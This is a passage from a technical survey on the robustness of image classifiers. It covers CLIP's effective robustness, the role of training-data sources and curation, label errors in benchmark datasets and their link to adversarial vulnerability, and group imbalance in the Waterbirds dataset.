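Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose ordinary models with 75 percent on ImageNet score 63 percent on ImageNetV2, and those with 85 percent score 75 percent. A CLIP model with 75 percent on ImageNet and 69 percent on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of $69 - 63 = 6$ points. An ordinary model with 85 percent on ImageNet and 75 percent on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of $75 - 75 = 0$, although it is more accurate than the CLIP model on both test sets.

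High effective robustness does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points against small changes between video frames. But on the hardest frames, the adversarially trained versions of one common network were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

In one study, only more varied training data improved robustness to several natural distribution shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. Two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images had 1.1 and −0.23 points, so a very large dataset did not guarantee any gain.

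### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language in training, the use of written phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out size by citing earlier experiments, including those of Taori and colleagues. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on both test sets, but the less accurate model stays on the same curve. Size therefore affects accuracy but not effective robustness, as long as the kind of images stays the same. These experiments do not cover larger web crawls that also bring in different kinds of images, as they often do.

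To test the role of language, the team needed one set of images with both class labels and natural captions. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team traced them through an old list of web addresses and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. The result, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text names the correct class for 94 percent of them. One photograph labelled "drake", for example, has the title "Reflected Duck".

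The team then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same images and the same type of image network. Both fell roughly on the curve of ordinary ImageNet models. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's text network, already trained on all 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

A second experiment removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust. Fang and colleagues started with an image network trained on these images without text, then trained it to classify the ImageNet classes using the 1.7 million images whose text contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent, and the two models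 had similar effective robustness.

Changing the wording of the test phrases in over a hundred ways produced no gain in effective robustness beyond what came from making the model less accurate. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses also showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was the kind of images it was trained on. If this is right, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

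The argument is convincing, but it does not identify which properties of the images matter. The experiments also used only two main datasets, and the CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions reached just 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Curves for different training sets meet at random-guessing accuracy, so differences in robustness are harder to detect in weak models.

### Mixing web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining several sources of images could produce a model with the strengths of each. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million images from each of six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a test set of household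 objects in unusual positions and settings. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same trend.

A model trained on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a general web crawl, had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. A model trained on all 30 million images also had an effective robustness between those two.

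Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with a toy problem like that of Schmidt and colleagues, but with no attacker and with different class centres for the training data and the two test sets: $\theta$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For large samples in many dimensions, a simple linear classifier has these accuracies:

$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = \Phi\big(k\, s_1 \cos(\theta_1,\theta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_2 = \Phi\big(k\, s_2 \cos(\theta_2,\theta)\big)$$

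The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The cosines measure how similar the training data are to each test set, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how clear the test examples are. The factor $k$ is the same in both formulas and grows with the square root of the number of training examples.

Suppose the values inside the brackets are 1 and 0.5, which gives accuracies of 84 and 69 percent. Four times as many examples would double the values to 2 and 1 and raise the accuracies to 98 and 84 percent. The ratio of the two values stays at 2 to 1, so the model moves along a fixed curve. Only a different kind of training data changes the ratio. Mixing two datasets averages their centres, which gives a ratio between the two original ratios.

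Nguyen and colleagues compared each mixture with the best single source for a particular shift, but a developer may not know in advance which source that is. A mixture may still be the safest choice when the shift is unknown. However, they found that adding a source can dilute a strength the dataset already has, even when the total number of images doubles.

### Drawings among the photographs

Several standard tests of robustness consist of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects. Models trained on ImageNet do badly on these tests, while CLIP does well. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether CLIP does well because it saw many such images in training. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. At least 7.9 percent of the images in a 200-million-image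 version of LAION were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent in ImageNet.

A CLIP model trained on 57 million images, almost all of them photographs, scored 17.8 percent on renditions, while one trained on 57 million random LAION images scored 39.6 percent. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the first model's score to 40.8 percent and lowered its accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The relative gap in scores between the two kinds of training set was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles therefore came from examples of those styles in its training data.

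Training on renditions does not explain CLIP's robustness on ImageNetV2, which contains photographs. On shifted test sets of photographs, the model trained without renditions had as much effective robustness as the models trained on ordinary LAION data. Something about web photographs themselves must account for this robustness, but the experiment does not show what.

### Four controlled mixtures of styles

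In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) examined how well CLIP generalizes when its training data cover only some styles, or only some classes within a style. They combined ImageNet-Captions with DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (crude doodles). They chose 15 classes for testing, including banana, lion and saxophone. To test sketches, for example, they showed a model sketches of these 15 classes and had it choose among all 345.

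They trained CLIP on four mixtures of similar total size and, as a reference, on a fifth that included the test classes in the test style. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Training images | Clipart (%) | Sketches (%) | Quickdraw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and all styles except the test style | 27.4 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| Photographs and the other 330 classes in the test style | 17.1 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
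| Photographs, all other styles, and the other 330 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 28.1 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

Adding images in other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5 to 30.1 percent. The model reached 44.3 percent after training on sketches of the test classes, so the other styles closed a little over two fifths of the gap. Clipart and paintings helped most, while infographics and quickdraw contributed little or slightly reduced accuracy. Closing the rest of the gap required many sketches of the test classes, because accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number.

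More surprisingly, sketches of the other 330 classes did not help the model recognise sketches of the 15 test classes. With the other styles present, they lowered accuracy from 30.1 to 28.1 percent, though this drop is only about twice the standard deviation between runs. Without the other styles, the drop on clipart was clearer, from 20.3 to 17.1 percent.

A follow-up experiment gives the best evidence that partial coverage can do harm. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the 330 classes that appeared as sketches in training. They replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the 345 possible answers, so that the shortcut could no longer favour a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 28.1 to 36.9 percent, and from 19.2 to 27.1 percent when the training data did not include the other styles. Ordinary classifiers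 trained on labels showed the same weakness, so it is not limited to training on captions.

The effect also depends on what else is in the data. When Kempf and colleagues used CC12M, a web dataset of about 10 million captioned images, as the base, adding partial sketches alone cut accuracy from 48.3 to 41.7 percent. With the other styles present, partial sketches raised accuracy slightly, from 51.2 to 51.7 percent. They attribute the difference to the many sketches already in CC12M. Adding a new style for only some classes may therefore create a spurious correlation between style and class, which broader coverage can weaken.

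### Features and circuits shared across styles

Kempf and colleagues also looked inside the networks to find out why variety helped. They extracted interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each class, they compared the most important features for images in different styles. Models trained on more styles relied more on the same features across styles, with the overlap 4.1 points higher for sketches and 7.1 points higher for clipart.

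This analysis used models trained on CC12M because the autoencoder had found only poorly interpretable features in models trained on the much smaller ImageNet-Captions. This may mean that training data affect how interpretable a network's features are, but the two datasets differ in content as well as size, and the team did not investigate further.

Quickdraw was the one style that did not benefit from variety. A model trained on doodles of 330 classes recognised 50.7 percent of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7 percent of doodles from the 15 other classes used for testing. Half of the training captions named the style, so the team first suspected that the model was using the style names to separate doodles from other images. When they retrained the model without style names, its final embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but its accuracy on doodles of the test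 classes fell to 0.7 percent.

The team then compared the computations that led to the embeddings. They estimated how much the model's output would change if each neuron were switched off, kept the most important tenth of neurons in each layer, and traced the strongest connections between them. This gave them a circuit for each class and style, which is a map of the parts of the network that most affect its output. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, quickdraw circuits averaged 0.218 against those for other styles, while the other styles averaged 0.268. Quickdraw circuits also shared fewer important neurons with the others.

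The model thus appears to process doodles along a partly separate route. This route can work for classes the model has seen as doodles, but it cannot use what the model learned about a lion from photographs and paintings. The evidence for this explanation is correlational and comes mainly from one style. A stronger test would force the network to share circuits between doodles and other images, then check whether accuracy on new doodles improves. The experiment also shows a limit of explanations based only on embeddings, because the embeddings looked well aligned even though the computations behind them differed.

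### Comparing 36 models

Controlled experiments like these use fairly small datasets. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a team at ETH Zurich instead compared 36 existing models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The team altered ImageNet photographs with colour changes, two types of geometric mask, artificial backgrounds, and noise, blur and weather effects, and added a test set of artistic renditions. Unlike attacks with bounded pixel changes, these alterations could be large and did not use the model's gradients. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over all six categories, it followed a logarithmic trend in the number of training images, $x$:

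$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} x$$

The formula gives an ASR of about 36 percent for 1.2 million images and 23 percent for 22 billion, a drop of about three percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. The trend was steepest for artistic renditions, which is consistent with what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, that large web datasets contain many of them.

The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta that learn without labels or captions. Its ASR was 10.3 percent, although it had trained on only 142 million images, which its developers had selected partly for their similarity to curated datasets. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust. The ETH team took this as evidence that curation can matter more than size.

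The comparison cannot establish that, because the models differ in many ways at once. Larger datasets usually go with larger models, and in this sample the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. The team therefore fitted a second formula with the number of parameters, $N$, as a separate variable:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} x - 12.53 \log_{10} N$$

The benefit of ten times as much data falls from 3.16 points to 0.46, while a model ten times as large gains 12.53 points. For the largest DINOv2, with 1.14 billion parameters, the first formula predicts an ASR of 29.8 percent and the second predicts 20.4 percent. Model size thus accounts for nearly half of its apparent advantage. Curation may explain the remaining gap of about ten points, but so may DINOv2's training method, which differs from that of most of the other models, or the similarity between its selected images and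 the ImageNet photographs in the test. Swin V2 reached an ASR of 16.8 percent with just 14 million labelled images, better than many models trained on billions.

However, the second formula may understate the value of data. Most of the models trained on very large datasets were CLIP models and their relatives, and many of the CLIP models were less robust than the trend predicted, so a weakness of that group could be mistaken for a weak effect of data. Two CLIP models of the same design, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images selected by similar methods, had ASRs of 27.1 and 24.3 percent. This 2.8-point drop is close to the 2.5 points the first formula predicts and far from the 0.4 points the second predicts.

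Models of the same design also allow a fairer test of curation, with mixed results. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion images strictly filtered for quality had an average ASR of 24.0 percent, almost the same as the 24.3 percent of the model trained on 2.5 billion. The model trained on the strictly filtered images was more resistant to colour changes but less resistant to heavy masks. Under the strongest circular mask, its ASR was 87.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the other model. The ETH team suggests that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects, but did not check the images.

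Experiments that change only the data give better evidence that curation can help. Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024), in *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, ranked 3.4 billion web images by how well they matched their captions. With the same model and the same number of samples seen during training, training on the best-matched 40 percent gave higher ImageNet accuracy than training on the full set or on the best 20 percent. These figures do not measure robustness. Li and colleagues also found that larger models were more robust on most shifted test sets even at equal ImageNet accuracy, which is another reason not to attribute DINOv2's lead to its data alone.

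DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports a broader effect in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). Its models answer questions about images in text, so they are not direct equivalents of CLIP or DINOv2. The company compared training on an existing dataset with training on a curated version, keeping the architecture, training procedure and computation fixed. On nine benchmarks not used to design the curation, average accuracy rose from 52.2 to 59.4 percent, with gains on all nine. The curation combined removing duplicates, filtering, rebalancing and adding synthetic data, so the result does not separate the effect of selecting better images from that of creating new ones.

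## Wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the weaknesses they cause

Even the small datasets that researchers treat as reliable contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular datasets with an algorithm and paid people to check the examples it flagged. They confirmed 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test images (0.15 percent), 54 among CIFAR-10's 10,000 (0.54 percent) and 2,916 among the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set (5.8 percent). The average error rate over the ten datasets was 3.3 percent. These figures are all minimums, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm didn't flag.

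Later audits found more errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares CIFAR-10's test labels with about 50 human votes per image and finds that the most common vote contradicts the label in 0.8 percent of cases. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled ImageNet's whole validation set from scratch. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier figure, and found that a third of the images show objects from several classes.

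Wrong labels are a particular problem for robustness tests, because the builders of hard tests often keep only the images where existing models disagree with the label. These include mislabeled images that the models classified correctly. Among the 1,892 ImageNet images where all 66 of Guo's main classifiers disagreed with the label, 61 percent had a wrong label. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test of this kind, 32 percent of the images that came from ImageNet have no correct label. The problem is avoidable. ImageNet-A, whose builders had people pick out clear images after the screening, has a label error rate of about 10 percent, no worse than ImageNet's own.

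Even an error rate below 1 percent, as in CIFAR-10, can be harmful, because a few wrong labels in training data can affect many more inputs than the mislabeled ones.

### How one wrong label exposes its neighbours

A network's output usually changes gradually from one input to the next, so a network that has memorised wrong labels errs in a small region around each mislabelled example. If all possible inputs are spread evenly along a line one unit long, and five mislabelled training examples each create a wrong region 0.001 wide, the network errs on 0.5 percent of new inputs. But an attacker who can move any input by up to 0.01 in either direction can push every input within 0.01 of a wrong region into it. The vulnerable stretch around each example is therefore 0.021 wide, and if the stretches do not overlap, 10.5 percent of inputs are vulnerable. Shrinking the wrong regions to single points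 would remove the test error but still leave 10 percent of inputs vulnerable.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, tested this mechanism on an artificial version of MNIST. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise, and flipped the labels of a chosen fraction. They then trained a small network and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel. With little pixel noise, the examples of each class were too similar for the network to memorise the wrong labels. Its test error and adversarial error (the share of inputs it misclassified under attack) stayed low. With more pixel noise, the network memorised the wrong labels, and adversarial error rose faster than test error. In one setting, test error stayed close to zero over a range of noise rates while adversarial error jumped.

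The team also plotted the network's internal activity during training. After 20 steps the network had learned the true pattern but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and the attack found few adversarial examples. By step 160 the network had also fitted the wrong labels, and most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as expected from the mechanism.

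In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) found that adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels on both the full MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10, while test error grew much more slowly. In these experiments, with 10 percent label noise, an attack limit of 0.004, or about 1/255, was enough to raise adversarial error to 80 percent. With 70 percent label noise, a limit of 0.001 was enough.

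Adversarial training partly prevents this memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 percent of MNIST's 60,000 training images, an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels. It also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images, which it could not distinguish from mislabelled ones.

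Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, which vary the label noise directly, are evidence that memorised errors make a network more vulnerable to attack. They do not show that memorisation is the only cause, or even the main one, and ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10's nearly clean labels have a robust accuracy of zero under the usual attack. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), concludes that memorisation is not the source of adversarial vulnerability and attributes it to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the survey infers its conclusion from work on such features and cites no experiments on memorisation under attack.

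### A guarantee for every interpolating model

Paleka and Sanyal proved that with enough data, random label noise makes every interpolating model vulnerable, whatever its design. Their theorem concerns two classes and says that if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal{C})\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f,\mu) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\,\mu(\mathcal{C})$$

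Here $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\eta$ is the noise rate, the probability that any given label is wrong. The classifier $f$ is any classifier that fits all the training labels. The inputs come from a distribution $\mu$, $\mathcal{C}$ is any bounded region of the input space, and $\mu(\mathcal{C})$ is the share of inputs that fall inside it. The attacker can move an input by a distance of up to $\rho$. The adversarial risk $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}$ is the probability that a new input has a point within that distance where the prediction of $f$ differs from the input's true class. The covering number $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover $\mathcal{C}$, and $\delta$ is the probability of drawing a training sample for which the guarantee fails.

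The proof uses the fact that two points in the same ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart, so if a ball contains a mislabelled training example, an attacker can move any input of the same true class in that ball onto it. Some balls may contain almost no data, but a limited number of well-filled balls always hold a substantial share of the inputs. Once the training set is large enough, each of these well-filled balls very probably contains a mislabelled example.

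The line from the earlier example has a covering number of 100, because a ball of radius 0.005 on a line is an interval 0.01 wide. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the whole line, so that $\mu(\mathcal{C})=1$, with a noise rate of 5 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8\times 100}{0.05}\,\log\frac{200}{0.01} \;=\; 16{,}000 \times 9.90 \;\approx\; 158{,}000$$

With about 158,000 training examples, there is therefore a 99 percent probability that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable. If the data is evenly spread, about 18,400 examples are enough to put a wrong label in each of the 100 intervals with the same probability, which would leave nearly every input vulnerable. The theorem requires more examples because it has to hold for every distribution.

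For images, the theorem requires an impossibly large number of training examples. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every possible image and the attacker may change each pixel by up to $\rho$, the balls are small cubes, and their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for MNIST, with 784 pixels and $\rho = 0.2$, the theorem needs more than $10^{784}$ training examples. Their estimate is rough. Counting exactly, with five cubes along each dimension, gives a covering number of about $10^{548}$, which is still far too large. Yet the experiments showed the effect with about 50,000 examples.

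Real images fill only a small part of that space, but considering only this smaller region does not seem to solve the problem. Paleka and Sanyal checked this with the two points from CIFAR-10. If the data effectively had $k$ dimensions, a fourfold increase in the attack limit should compensate for a sevenfold drop in noise when $4^k = 7$, which gives $k \approx 1.4$. This is implausibly low for photographs of cats and trucks.

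A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions either, because Paleka and Sanyal constructed data on a high-dimensional sphere for which some classifier fits a noisy training set of exponential size and still resists nearly every attack. Random points on such a sphere lie far apart, so the classifier can enclose each wrong label in a tiny region that hardly any input can reach. Real networks evidently fit wrong labels in a more harmful way. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the region a network assigns to a wrong label is narrow among realistic images but spreads out in directions in which real images do not vary. An attacker could then reach the region by altering a photograph slightly in those directions, even if the photograph is some distance from the mislabelled one. They proved that a simple artificial classifier behaves this way and found signs of the same behaviour in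 neural networks, but a guarantee for real networks remains a conjecture.

### Human mistakes and random ones

The theorem assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but human errors are not spread evenly. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on human-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. After a majority vote of three annotators, about 9 percent of labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40 percent on CIFAR-100. They also trained networks on the original labels and on labels with random errors at the same rates. All the networks fitted their training labels. Random errors raised adversarial error more than human errors did on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

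The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images, which resemble few others, so each wrong label makes few inputs vulnerable. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 10 large groups of similar images and the other half to 10,000 small groups, and an attacker can turn an image into any other image in its group. There are 400 training examples, 200 of them in the large groups, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 88 percent of the large groups contain at least one, which makes about 44 percent of all inputs vulnerable. If the same number of errors all fall in the small groups, the 40 wrong labels affect at most 40 groups, which contain 0.2 percent of all inputs. Paleka and Sanyal proved a general version of this result. They also found that the images people had mislabelled were less typical of their class than the average image.

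*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) offers a second explanation by comparing human labelling errors on CIFAR-10 with synthetic ones. Networks learned more of the human errors without memorising them, so they would have given the same wrong answers even if they had not seen those images in training. In many of these errors, the wrong label was the most similar class, such as "horse" for a group of deer. When an error fits a broader pattern, the network can learn it without creating a separate pocket of wrong answers that an attacker could find. But the network does learn to label some deer as horses, and a test of adversarial robustness may miss this fault in ordinary use.

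Random label noise is also unusually harmful. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with the worst case, in which an attacker chooses which examples to mislabel. Random noise causes at least half as much adversarial risk as this worst case if inputs can be perturbed twice as far and the training set is somewhat larger. Experiments with random labels, including those on MNIST, therefore probably overstate how much ordinary annotation mistakes harm robustness.

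### Label noise from adversarial training itself

The attacks in adversarial training can also make correct labels wrong, and Bartoldson and colleagues' mixture of horse and dog is an extreme case. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that milder versions occur throughout the training set and cause robust overfitting. If an attack makes each image so ambiguous that its original label has only a 90 percent chance of being right, keeping the original labels is equivalent to 10 percent label noise. They prove a lower bound on this noise. For small attacks, the bound increases with the size of the attack and the ambiguity of the original images.

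To separate label noise from other effects of adversarial training, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the results fixed and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the attacks were large enough. It did not overfit when they replaced the attacks with random pixel noise of up to 80/255, which makes images harder to recognise without pushing them towards another class.

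They then trained one network adversarially and used its predicted probabilities to soften the labels for a second network, so that an ambiguous image could be labeled partly horse and partly dog. With the original labels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 47.35 percent and fell to 41.42 percent by the end of training. With the softened labels, it peaked at 49.05 percent and ended at 48.80 percent. On CIFAR-100, the softened labels reduced the drop after the peak from 5.04 points to 0.12.

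Softened labels can also help by discouraging overconfident predictions, so the improvement alone does not prove that label noise was the cause. The comparison with random pixel noise is stronger evidence. However, Wang and colleagues' generated images eliminated robust overfitting without any correction to the labels of attacked images. Label noise may therefore be most harmful when a network sees the same few images often enough to memorise them. The theory is not settled, and *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) observes that the ideas behind different ways of choosing labels for adversarial training sometimes contradict each other.

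### When memorised noise is harmless

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data exactly while still predicting new data well. Whether overfitting can be benign under attack depends on the setting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proved that it can be for a linear classifier adversarially trained on two classes of examples scattered around opposite centres, with a small share of wrong labels. Given enough input dimensions, the classifier fits every wrong label and still has close to the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack. With so many dimensions, the examples point in nearly unrelated directions, so the classifier can fit one wrong label with little effect on its other predictions.

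Hao and Zhang (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. They studied a model trained without adversarial training, the one that fits all the noisy training data with the smallest weights. As the training set grows, the model's ordinary error falls to zero, but its error under an attack of any fixed size grows without limit, even though the true relationship is robust.

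The model fits the noise by putting weight on many input features that hardly vary. Suppose 10,000 such features each have a typical variation of 0.01 and the model gives each an unnecessary weight of 0.1. On an ordinary input the effects mostly cancel, and the typical error is $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.01\times 0.1 = 0.1$. An attacker can make the effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. The vector of extra weights has length $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.1 = 10$, so an attack of length 0.1 can change the prediction by 1, ten times the ordinary error. When the labels contain no noise, Hao and Zhang's model can fit them without the extra weight and stays robust. Penalising large weights does not solve the problem, because under certain further conditions no strength of penalty makes both the ordinary error and the error under attack small. Hao and Zhang also proved a parallel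 result for a simplified model of neural networks.

The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues assume adversarial training, few wrong labels, an attack too small to bridge the gap between the classes, and more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would need more than 2.5 billion dimensions each, but they have 3,072. Neural networks are not linear in the pixels, so benign overfitting could still occur in practice, but the experiments with random labels agree better with Hao and Zhang.

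### Finding and removing wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues found their candidates with confident learning, a method that compares each label with the predictions of a model that has not trained on that label. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, train on all but one, and record the model's class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every image has a prediction.
2. For each class, calculate the model's average confidence in that class among images that carry its label. An image labelled "cat" counts as a probable dog if its probability for "dog" is above the average for images labelled "dog".
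3. From these counts, estimate how often each true class occurs with each given label. If the estimated share of correct labels is 97 percent, about 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong.
4. Rank the images by the probability of their given label minus the highest probability of any other class. An image labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.10 for "cat" and 0.85 for "dog" scores −0.75. Flag the 300 images with the lowest scores.

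People still need to check the flags. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged image to five people and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average across the ten datasets, 51 percent of the checked flags were real errors, but on CIFAR-10 only 54 of 275 were. False alarms included a correctly labelled view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, which was unlike other pictures in its class. In *Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for person detection on small devices, only 12 to 16 percent of the flags were real errors, so its developers judged the method too labour-intensive for their much larger training sets.

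The first step, training on only part of the data, is essential because a network that has memorised a wrong label predicts that label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, developed a method that works on a network that has already memorised wrong labels. For each image, they compute which parameters would change to make the network fit the label better, then check whether that pattern is more typical of another class. They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent human labelling errors, which had fitted 99 percent of the wrong labels. Comparing the network's predictions with the labels found about 1 percent of the errors, while the new method found 72 percent, and 97 percent of the images it flagged were mislabelled. Over 22 noisy settings, retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by 11.6 points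 on average. Confident learning did about as well but took roughly 100 times as much computation. The team did not measure adversarial robustness.

Measured gains in robustness are much smaller. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network classified them correctly under attack during training, then removed the lowest 20 percent. They tested standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. The table gives the results for two sizes of training attack, with a test attack of 8/255 throughout.

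| Training method and attack | Robust accuracy, all images (%) | Robust accuracy, 20% removed (%) | Unattacked accuracy, all images (%) | Unattacked accuracy, 20% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 48.12 | 48.24 | 83.92 | 82.26 |
| Standard, 12/255 | 48.95 | 49.22 | 76.08 | 77.85 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 48.18 | 49.35 | 81.73 | 78.16 |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 45.40 | 46.85 | 76.56 | 73.53 |

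Robust accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points, but in three of the four cases accuracy on unattacked images fell by more than robust accuracy rose. Removing the same share of images made a considerably larger network less robust. The team inspected the removed images and found that many were ambiguous and that wrong labels did not account for the problem, so this was not strictly a test of label cleaning.

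For CIFAR-10, correcting the labels can probably add little, since even a 9 percent rate of human labelling errors did little harm to robustness in Paleka and Sanyal's experiment. Sanyal and colleagues state that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They attribute much of the remaining weakness to overly simple boundaries between classes, which run too close to many correctly labelled images. More detailed labels helped. A network trained on CIFAR-100's 100 narrow classes, with its predictions then merged into the dataset's 20 broad ones, had a lower adversarial error at every attack size than a network trained directly on the broad classes.

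## Rare combinations of bird and background in the Waterbirds dataset

Correct labels are not enough when a training set has too few examples of the cases in which a shortcut fails. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study this problem. They took birds from one collection of photographs and landscapes from another, and pasted most landbirds onto land and most waterbirds onto water. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the sizes of the four resulting groups, although their table interchanges "land" and "water" throughout. With the names corrected, the 4,795 training images divide as follows:

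| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
| Waterbirds | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these images correctly, or 95 percent, but it would misclassify all 240 images in the two rare groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average but only 60.0 percent on its worst group. The network had fitted all 240 exceptions in the training set, but it generalised poorly to new ones. The same thing happened with natural photographs in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. Standard training reached 94.8 percent accuracy on average and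 41.1 percent on the worst group.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to discard images from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, less than 5 percent of the dataset. The background then matches the bird in exactly half of the images, so it no longer helps predict the label.

Upsampling keeps all the images but draws equally often from each group. In 4,795 draws, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while each image of a landbird on land has about a one in three chance of appearing. Upweighting has the same effect on average, but it multiplies the loss on rare images instead of repeating them.

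Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the goal of training. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, whereas group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

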